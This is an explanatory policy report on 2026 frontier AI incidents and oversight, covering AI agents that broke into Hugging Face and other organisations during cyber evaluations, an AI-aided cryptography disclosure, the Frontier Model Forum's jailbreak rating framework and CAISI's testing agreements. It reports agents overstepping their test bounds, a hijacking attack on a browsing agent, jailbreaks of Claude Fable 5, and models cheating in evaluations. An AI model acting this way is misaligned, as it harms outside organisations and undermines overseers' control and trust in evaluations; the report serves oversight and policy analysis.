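In the summer of 2026, several developers had to report that their models had entered other organisations' systems, which is more serious than a weakness. The dates show where a warning could have come sooner.

The largest case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into it between 11 and 13 July during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. The report came out 37 days later, on 26 August, together with reports from the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

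The first public warning therefore came from the victim, when OpenAI did not know it had anything to report. A rule requiring the company to give notice within, say, 24 hours of discovery would not have produced an earlier warning, but closer monitoring of the agents might have.

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during tests between July and September.

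Anthropic's earliest case came roughly three months before the attack on Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed it at the time and told the other FMF members that a supposedly closed test had reached real systems, OpenAI could have checked its own tests before July. Such a check is much less disruptive than delaying a release, so even a company in a hurry would have had reason to do it. But Anthropic could not have warned anyone until it noticed the breach itself. An early warning is even more useful when developers share an evaluation contractor, because the same faulty set-up can affect every customer. The contractor could also alert them all without waiting for any developer to admit a mistake.

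In Australia the delay was much longer, at 84 days. The Medicare portal, part of the country's public health insurance system, was accessed on 18 June, and the Australian government received notice on 10 September. An incident report should include the date of discovery, because it shows whether detection or notification was slow. Either kind of delay leaves people with records in such a system unable to protect themselves in the meantime.

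The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has no documented role in any of these cases. The last item on its list of information-sharing news is the May 2026 brief, published before the incidents became public. The FMF keeps its exchanges confidential, so this is only weak evidence that it did nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after the incidents, but other companies can't learn what to look for from a pause alone.

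The agreement would also have covered these cases only in part. A model that breaks into outside systems unprompted shows offensive hacking and autonomy, both of which the FMF gives as examples of capabilities of concern. A badly isolated test does not fit that category, because the fault is in the test environment rather than the model. Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government had signed the agreement, so someone had to warn them another way.

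### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

By the end of the year, AI developers had passed a warning to the US government before any known harm occurred. It concerned cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep messages, payments and software updates secure. Many of these methods rely on problems that today's computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so NIST has published standards for replacement methods, known as post-quantum cryptography.

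Anthropic published a separate finding on 30 November, in a set of four papers based on work by unreleased Claude models. One paper describes a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the mathematical problems behind two of the NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, faster than earlier methods could. The new method is faster only with keys much larger than anyone uses. With real keys it is far slower than existing methods, according to the Anthropic statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). Anthropic still considered both standards among the strongest available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the type of mathematics behind them.

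Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government before it published the papers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that word spread among researchers after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. For days afterwards, people speculated that AI companies were hiding a discovery that would make modern encryption useless. The papers ended that fear about this result. Three independent researchers who had reviewed the main paper told NPR that the attack was completely impractical, and publication let others check that judgement.

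The government warning came two days later, on 2 December, when the NSA announced that AI companies had told the government about new discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use today. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, compared this with a joint statement that the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued the same day. The joint statement also mentioned the discoveries, but said they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods and to remove several older methods, including some that websites and software makers use widely.

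The NSA did not say that anyone had broken those older methods. None of them had approval for national security systems in the first place, so the list reveals little about what the companies had found. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) noted that the joint statement did not identify the affected systems either.

Late that evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's advice in a joint statement, urging organisations to adopt the NIST standards as soon as possible. The statement did not describe any discovery, but Matthew Prince, the head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something," in a post quoted by Reuters (2026) and La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. He called it a big deal and said the details would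 have to wait.

The undisclosed discovery was probably separate from the one in Anthropic's papers. The NSA referred to several companies, and its guidance left the lattice-based standards unchanged. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the Financial Times reported that a different finding had prompted the authorities' concern. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that there had been a discovery and called it new and valid. He too said there was no immediate danger. The information had therefore reached at least one allied government, but how it did so is not public.

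Before its public warning, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small, separate team in close contact with the agency. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes this to the New York Times and the Financial Times, and notes that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it. OpenAI had reportedly already sealed off its cryptography research from the rest of the company. If the reports are accurate, the companies' warning led the government to ask for limits on the research behind it.

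#### Why this warning was easier to give

Philip Reiner, who heads the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, told CBS News in *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that "the labs disclosed responsibly". The public evidence supports him on the main point, since the companies went to the government and officials acted. But the dates on which the companies made the discoveries and told the NSA are not public, so nobody outside can compare the delay with the 84 days in the Medicare case.

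The companies also had much better incentives to report than in the summer. Reporting a mathematical discovery shows how capable a developer's models are, while reporting an intrusion by its own agents means admitting a failure and risking lawsuits. The companies could not solve the problem by themselves anyway, because the weak encryption was in other people's systems.

There was also a strong reason to hurry, because intelligence agencies can collect encrypted data now and read it once they have the means. Every month of delay exposes more data. But operators deciding which equipment to replace first would benefit from knowing which encryption methods are in danger, and the government has not disclosed this. Companies that received a briefing, such as Cloudflare, can plan better than those that only read the public advice.

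The NSA protects American systems, but as the country's main signals intelligence agency it also intercepts other countries' communications. A new way of breaking encryption is useful for that work, so the agency has a reason to keep the method secret for longer than the safety of ordinary users requires. Nothing public suggests that it has done so here, and publishing an attack before people can defend themselves would be reckless. An outside check on how long the secrecy lasts would still be valuable.

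Commenting on Anthropic's published papers, MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to try to break cryptography, because only such attempts can justify trust in it. The reported pause would move such testing into closed teams, where fewer people could repeat it. A pause may be the right choice when a discovery threatens systems in use, but it becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts.

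The FMF has no documented role in the disclosure. All six of its members except Meta signed the companies' statement, as did Apple, Cloudflare and Oracle, which are not members. This group of signatories makes sense for replacing encryption, which depends on companies that run networks and make devices. The developers also did not need an intermediary to reach the government. Defense One (2026) reported that in August an NSA official had already spoken of many conversations with frontier model companies. The agency was also taking a central part in the government's new arrangements for evaluating advanced models.

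## Common methods for judging dangerous capabilities and safeguards

A company that receives a warning has to decide how serious it is, but the sender may have used a different scale. Each developer's frontier safety framework has its own risk levels, triggers for stronger safeguards and vocabulary. If one company announces that a new model has reached a "high" level of cyber capability, a rival can't tell whether its own model would also count as high. Without a common measure, companies also find it harder to check whether their rivals are holding back.

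The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has tried to narrow these differences with technical reports on safety frameworks and, more recently, a common rating for jailbreaks.

### Three companies, one risk

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 13 February 2026, reports that all six FMF members treat advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The table compares three members' thresholds at that date. The wording for Anthropic and Google DeepMind comes from the report, and OpenAI's comes from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

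| Company | Cyber threshold | What the company must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or writing complex malware | What counts as "significantly" and "sophisticated" |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | How much harm the help would add, and how much is severe |
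| OpenAI | High: the model removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Critical: the model can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help | What counts as a bottleneck, and how well defended a hardened target is |

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February, when it also weakened its pledge to pause development, so the table shows its earlier wording.

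The same test result could lead one company to add safeguards and another to release the model as it is, because their thresholds differ. For example, a model might be able to find zero-days in popular software, but only if an expert guides it through every step. Anthropic could decide that this model crosses its threshold, because it makes an expert much more productive. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much severe harm would follow. OpenAI's Critical level would not apply, since the model needs human help, but its High level might apply if the expert's time had been the bottleneck. Amazon's threshold concerns what a model does for someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of offensive cyber operations, and such a person could not guide this model.

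The companies disagree on what counts as cyber risk. Meta's framework includes widespread economic damage from fraud and scams, whereas Anthropic excludes fraud from the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to its Claude Fable 5 model.

### Where the members agree

The Frontier Model Forum found two dangers that recur in its members' frameworks. One is a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. The other is a system that can carry out a whole attack without human intervention, and so could attack many targets at once, day and night. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major increase in danger.

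This agreement is fairly shallow. The FMF acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant" help, which makes safety standards hard to compare across companies. Several frameworks also refer to attacks on well-protected systems, but there is little consensus on what counts as well protected.

The frameworks also include little about highly skilled, well-funded attackers, such as state-backed hacking groups. The FMF suggests that these groups may gain less from AI at first and may heed international norms more, but it accepts that they could do great harm. A developer whose framework covers only novices could miss a model that makes an already dangerous group much faster.

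Another open question is whether companies should count small amounts of help to many people. Suppose 10,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of carrying out a damaging attack, and a new model raises this to 0.2%. No individual gets much help, but the expected number of damaging attacks rises from 10 to 20. A company might decide the model is below its threshold if it looks at one attacker at a time, but not if it adds up the harm from all of them.

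### From a threat to a decision

The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) reports describe a similar process for every company. The company starts with a threat model of who might attack, what they would need, and which steps usually stop them. It then tests whether its AI model would help with those steps. For cyber risks, the FMF recommends writing down the threat model's assumptions, using past attacks to build scenarios, and revising them as criminals find new uses for AI.

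The company also has to choose what kind of threshold to use:

- A compute threshold depends on how much computing power went into training. It is easy to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more danger.
- A capability threshold depends on what the model can do. Companies use this kind most often for cyber risks, though it is hard to design tests that measure the abilities most closely linked to harm.
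- A risk threshold depends on the likelihood or severity of harm. It addresses the danger directly but requires estimates that nobody can make reliably.
- An outcome threshold depends on whether the model would help bring about a specific scenario, such as a break-in at a well-protected company. Realistic and complete scenarios are hard to write.

The FMF suggests combining methods. A company could use computing power to decide which models need attention, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable in ways relevant to the risk.

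Any such comparison needs a baseline, and the result depends on which one is used. It could be last year's model, the best model on the market, or an attacker with a search engine. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) left the choice of baseline as an open question that might benefit from common practice across the industry. At that time, the Forum's members were still developing standard ways to assess capabilities and check whether safeguards work.

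Assessment methods also differ. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes an assessment as usually consisting of several structured tests followed by an analysis of the results. Developers choose their tests partly according to their resources, the capabilities they expect the model to have, and their release plans. These are sensible reasons for variation, but a company short of time could also use them to justify weaker tests. The report covers tests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research, and notes that some developers also test for deception. It leaves out the effectiveness of safeguards and the use of outside assessors, which the Forum covered in separate reports in June and August 2025.

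By February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) still considered two large questions open: how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold, and how test results translate into real risk. In the ten months since its report on assessments, the FMF had given members a common vocabulary and order of work, but each company still chose its own tests and made the final decision.

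For biological risks, companies also decide how much of the evidence to share. The FMF's reporting tiers of March 2025 keep some test results out of public view because a detailed account of where a model helps with a dangerous experiment could help someone carry it out. But these results are probably often the most informative, so someone who compares two companies using only public documents may miss the most important differences.

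### How the jailbreak rating works

The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete common method is its Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats. The Forum had released version 1.0 by 9 November 2026 and asked for public comments until 21 December. The framework rates only jailbreaks that have already worked and that unlock cyber abilities. The Forum wants organisations to rate the same jailbreak the same way and to fix dangerous faults before minor ones.

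An assessor scores the jailbreak from 0 to 3 in four categories. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the two ends of each scale:

| Category | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target, and nobody can adapt it to others | The jailbreak works, without a redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
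| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to keep steering the model | A novice can, with little effort, get the model to carry out an automated attack task |
| Ease of discovery | Finding the jailbreak takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two ease categories measure likelihood. The assessor adds the scores to get a rating between low and critical, but capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling on that rating. If the attacker gains nothing, it doesn't matter how easy the jailbreak is to use. According to Tom's Hardware, the FMF says that a score of 0 does not make a jailbreak harmless, and that the developer should handle it through its ordinary usage policies and standard security ratings.

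The capability gain scale compares a jailbroken model with other tools for a score of 0 and with the same model without safeguards for a score of 3, so a weak model that has lost all its safeguards could fit both scores. It would presumably score 0, since the framework concerns abilities that attackers could not already get elsewhere.

The baseline also rises as other tools improve. Anthropic gave an example in July 2026, when it published its own draft scale after a reported jailbreak had led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from December 2021, would have been severe when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now score zero for capability gain, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

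Anthropic's draft has four similar categories and five levels, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor may not lower the calculated level but may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses. Tom's Hardware found the FMF's framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it. In the FMF's announcement, Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked security experts "across member companies" for putting the framework together. Amazon and Google DeepMind said they had contributed. Meta was the only member without a statement in the announcement.

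### A worked example

In this example both the scores and the boundaries between tiers are invented. Suppose a total of 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 is medium, 7 to 9 is high and 10 to 12 is critical. A researcher reports a jailbreak to a developer, whose security team scores it as follows:

| Category | At first | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 |
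| Ease of deployment | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |
| Tier | Medium | High |

At first the developer plans to fix the jailbreak after two others that are more serious. Then someone posts the method online. The model's behavior hasn't changed, but anyone can now find the technique, so the jailbreak's total score rises by two points and fixing it becomes more urgent.

The example also shows why the capability gain score needs to limit the overall rating. A jailbreak that scores 1 for capability gain and 3 in every other category would total 10, making it critical even though the attacker gets little more than existing tools provide. A ceiling could hold it at medium. A jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain and 0 elsewhere would total only 3, but it might still give a well-funded group almost the full offensive power of the model. A floor could lift it out of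 the low tier. Without a high enough floor, the rating would miss the risk from skilled attackers, as the companies' frameworks do.

Small disagreements between assessors can also change the tier. If a second assessor had given the original jailbreak a 2 for scope, the total would have been 7, which falls in the high tier. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is still testing whether different people reach similar ratings and whether the ratings match real differences in risk. Agreement alone would not show that the ratings match risk, since people can apply a poor scale consistently. According to Tom's Hardware, the FMF advised against relying on the system while it remains a work in progress.

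The tier is mainly for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first and for discussing them with researchers and policymakers in common terms. When the FMF announced the framework, it did not set repair deadlines for any tier or require companies to restrict a model. Two companies could therefore agree that a jailbreak is critical, yet one could block the affected requests that day while the other waited for its next update.

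#### What software security learned from scores

The closest precedent is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US government agencies long used its scores to decide how quickly to repair flaws, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts. But a CVSS base score does not reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a decision method that accounts for such factors.

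Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, expected the same weakness in Anthropic's draft, and the FMF's four categories do not remove it. A jailbreak that may produce some harmful text from a customer service chatbot could do far more damage against an AI agent with access to a company's live systems. Kumari's *Explained* reports that Microsoft, an FMF member, recommends judging an incident by consequences such as unauthorised access rather than by the jailbreak technique alone.

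A model's developer often does not know what its customers have connected to the model, so it could not account for those connections in a single score. The developer can still use the tier to decide which fault to repair first, but each customer would need to assess its own systems separately. Resilient Cyber doubts that most organisations will do this, because few did it for CVSS.

### Methods written by the companies they assess

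The FMF mostly bases its methods on what its members already do. Its report on capability assessments mainly describes members' practices, and its consensus on cyber thresholds is what their frameworks have in common. The jailbreak rating resembles a draft that one member had published four months earlier.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median company scored 18%. A company that adopted the group's best practice for every criterion would score 54%. Some of the criteria may not suit AI well, so the exact percentages should be read with caution. Guidance that collected these best practices would triple the median score but leave almost half of the benchmark unmet. Guidance limited to what every member already accepts would probably achieve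 much less.

A moving baseline creates a subtler problem. If one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of its competitors' models give attackers less that they couldn't already get, so the ratings of those jailbreaks fall even if nobody cheats. A good argument for the moving baseline is that blocking an ability anyone can get elsewhere mostly inconveniences legitimate users. But ratings that measure only the danger each jailbreak adds can stay low while the total danger grows.

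The Fable 5 case shows how much judgments of danger depend on the baseline. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the work that the reported jailbreak had unlocked. On that evidence, the jailbreak added almost no capability, but the US government had considered the danger serious enough to act. Anthropic may well have been right, but it had a stake in the finding because its product was off the market. In AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, outside researchers make the broader complaint that companies assess reports about their own models internally and have an incentive to play down their severity.

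The companies can reply that only they have the necessary data. They see attempted misuse, test models before anyone else can, and can run versions without safeguards. The FMF's scale depends on such access, because to score capability gain as a 3, an assessor must know how capable the model is of attacks without safeguards. Without the companies' cooperation, an independent body would often have to guess at this.

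This strongly supports involving the companies but only weakly supports giving them the final word. Outsiders can already compare the safeguards of models on the market. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* tested four frontier models with the same attacks under the same conditions, and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest and none in the two strongest. Companies had usually compared each model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, so a developer could truthfully report progress with every release and still be far behind a competitor.

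Companies can also give outsiders access that the public doesn't have. After the Fable 5 report, CAISI confirmed that Anthropic's improved filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Resilient Cyber. CAISI's check covered only that repair, not the model's general resistance to jailbreaks, but it shows that outsiders can help evaluate a developer's safeguards.

At least two proposals would move that judgement away from the developers. Resilient Cyber would prefer a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI weaknesses. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce reported jailbreaks and judge their severity themselves. The developers would still have to provide much of the access and data.

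## Testing agreements with the United States government

CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its staff test models for abilities that could threaten national security, then give their findings to the developer and other government agencies. CAISI has no known power to stop a release.

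### From the first agreements to a second new name

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding under which the institute would receive major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

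*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memorandums as not legally binding. The institute therefore could not go to court if a company withheld a model.

The institute stayed inside NIST when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). He had explained the idea at an awards ceremony a week earlier. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying that people want "a place to go" to ask whether someone has checked a model, but that "we're not going to regulate it".

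CAISI's name changed again in autumn 2026. After a White House lunch with AI executives on 29 September, President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but nearly all its agreements and published results use the older name.

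The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are much the same as in 2025. The centre still concentrates on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that favours dangers a test can already measure. It fits less well with risks such as a model behaving differently during testing, though the centre's researchers have at least published a post on models that cheat in evaluations.

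### What changed in May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier ones, which MeriTalk identified as those with Anthropic and OpenAI, to match the Trump administration's priorities. A comparison of the 2024 announcement with NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives an idea of the differences:

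| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before release, with further assessment afterwards |
| Stated purpose | Evaluating capabilities and safety risks, and finding ways to reduce them | Evaluating national security risks, prompting voluntary improvements, and informing the government about AI capabilities and international competition |
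| Other participants | The British institute | Evaluators from across the US government |
| Classified testing | Not mentioned | Supported |

The British institute is missing from the second announcement, but the two governments have continued to test models together.

The government does not appear to have published the text of any of these agreements, so outsiders do not know how long before release a company must hand over a model, whether it must hand over every major model, or how it can withdraw. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation.

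Neither announcement names Meta or Amazon, though both companies belong to the FMF. xAI has a testing agreement but is not an FMF member. Meta may have signed an agreement privately or shared particular models, but there is no public evidence of either. It could also submit models under the executive order of 2 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the order provides for voluntary government review before release.

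### How an evaluation works

Suppose Google DeepMind gives CAISI early access to a new model. If the ordinary version refuses to write an attack program, the testers cannot tell whether the model cannot write one or has only been trained to refuse. Developers therefore frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST. Testers can measure the model's abilities on such a version, then use the ordinary one to check how well the safeguards work. NIST has not said which documents, such as the results of a developer's own tests, must come with the model.

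CAISI's staff then test the model in the areas that concern them. This can involve tests like DualChem, which CAISI developed with the company Scale AI and which has 600 dual-use chemistry questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising compounds. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October 2026 that Scale had run the test on about 30 frontier models. The models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly.

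Scale also found that models usually answered even when they had classified a question as dual-use. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though researchers had expected them to. Because the questions are private, developers cannot train their models on them. Still, a high score shows only that a model can answer the questions. To measure how much it helps novices, testers would need to compare novices who use it with novices who don't.

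Experts from other agencies may join the evaluation. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. According to its published duties, CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so another agency may lead classified ones.

The developer decides how to respond to the feedback it receives, and may change the model, add a filter, or release the model as planned. Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of their work with the government, but NIST has not said whether companies need permission to do so, or whether they must disclose bad results along with good ones. A company could therefore advertise that the government had tested its model without mentioning what the testers found.

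NIST does not describe rival developers as recipients of test results. A company that would delay its release if a competitor did the same therefore learns nothing about that competitor from the tests, which limits what testing can do about the race between developers. Testing can still lead each company to fix problems in its own model.

### Flaws that testers found

CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026. These included evaluations of models after their release and of some state-of-the-art models that their developers had still not released. Companies keep models private for many reasons, so this does not show that CAISI held them back. NIST did not publish a list of the evaluations or say how many revealed a serious problem.

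The early tests were more public. In 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before deployment, and the UK institute published an account of the o1 evaluation on 18 December.

The clearest example of a useful finding is from 2025. According to CyberScoop, work with NIST uncovered two new vulnerabilities in an OpenAI agent that could operate a computer and use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting them. Researchers then combined the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, a known technique in which an attacker corrupts the information an agent reads while it works.

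The combination could have let a skilled attacker get past OpenAI's protections, control the computer systems the agent could reach during that session, and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. For example, if someone had asked the agent to compare prices while it was logged in to their email, a malicious shopping page could have hijacked the agent and let the attacker read that email.

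UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the companies' work with both institutes as finding and fixing such vulnerabilities. OpenAI wrote about the danger in the past tense, which suggests that it had already fixed the problem. The researchers looked for a way to combine flaws that the engineers had judged separately. A developer's own staff could have done this too, but people who did not build the protections have less reason to assume that they work.

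After the reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, CAISI also tested Anthropic's improved filter. In both cases, the company could fix the fault without abandoning the product.

### Published results are mostly about Chinese models

CAISI has published far more about Chinese open-weight models, which it can test without an agreement. NIST evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, on cyber skills, software engineering, science and mathematics. It found that the model was the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models.

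By the following summer, the gap looked small in some areas. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model, released in June, as similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It rated the model's cyber skills as similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

CAISI compares models on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time (odds of 10 to 1). GLM-5.2 may also have been harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. But NIST (2026) cautioned that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards anyway.

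In July the American and British institutes tested the cyber skills of Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, evaluators gave the model initial access to a simulated company network that was deliberately vulnerable and had no active defenders. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps across four subnetworks. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

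A different test had 41 tasks that each required a model to produce a full exploit. Leading American models succeeded in 20 of them and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder. The two results are compatible because a model may work through a weakly defended network with known methods and still fail at the harder task of building a complete exploit.

These assessments help companies and governments that are considering Chinese models. They also benefit American developers, whose products mostly perform better. They provide little evidence about whether the companies with testing agreements have dangerous models.

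#### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while they implemented the new executive order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible in a letter released on 30 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that this would help both American developers and the people who build tests.

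Two assessments came out despite the pause, of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and Kimi K3 later that month, so officials either allowed exceptions or relaxed the instruction for a time. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, still complained that CAISI was refusing to publish findings on how Chinese models manipulate content. By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

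NIST has issued guidance under the CAISI name on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. This guidance can help every developer, but it does not replace test results, which customers and researchers could use to compare one company's claims with another's.

### Money, time and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. If it carried out its 40 evaluations in the 20 months after the first agreements, it completed about two a month and could have spent at most an average of about $420,000 of its budget on each. That budget also has to cover guidance, research and work on standards. Companies and other agencies may provide some of the computing power and staff, but relying on the companies would make CAISI more dependent on the developers it assesses.

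Testing time is another constraint. NIST's announcements set no minimum period, but the two summer assessments give some idea of how long this work takes. The institutes published preliminary findings on Kimi K3, covering only cyber skills, at most 11 days after the model's release. The broader report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model's release. If a developer allowed a week before launch, CAISI could probably look for a few known dangers but would have little time to investigate a surprising result or check a fix.

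CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 it appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months. The Associated Press reported that Fall resigned, while Khanna cited public reports that the White House had ousted him. As of November, the head of NIST was also acting as CAISI's director, and other staff had left.

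Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, since CAISI could run better tests with a larger budget and still be unable to publish unwelcome results.

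### The case for voluntary access

Voluntary agreements are quick to set up and change. CAISI was able to begin work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 without waiting for a law. NIST says it drafted the 2026 agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with progress in AI. A law that prescribed particular tests could go out of date within months, and Congress might take much longer to amend it.

Cooperation also gives testers access and information that are hard to compel. A company that trusts CAISI can provide a model without safeguards, let its engineers explain the model's odd behaviour, and admit where its own tests are weak. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, so at least one developer seems to find the arrangement worthwhile.

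Secrecy is easier to justify for a model without safeguards and for detailed results from weapons tests, since both would be valuable to criminals and foreign governments. But CAISI could safely publish which model it tested, for how long and in which areas, and whether the developer had fixed any serious faults. This would show the public and rival companies which developers were cooperating.

Voluntary access works best with companies that already want to be careful, which is its main weakness. A developer that fears a bad result can stay out, send its model late or decline to supply a version without safeguards. Because the agreements are confidential, outsiders might never notice. A legal duty to provide access would address this without giving CAISI the power to approve or ban models, and companies could still share more than the law required. The duty would not protect the findings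 from political pressure, though, since officials could still keep the results from the public.

A company that cooperates fully still decides whether to release its model. Suppose CAISI finds two days before launch that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and the developer needs three months to build a reliable safeguard. The developer could wait and lose customers to a rival, or release the model with a weaker filter. CAISI could warn other agencies, which might have powers of their own, but nothing public in its agreements requires the developer to wait.

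## How the US government came to influence model releases

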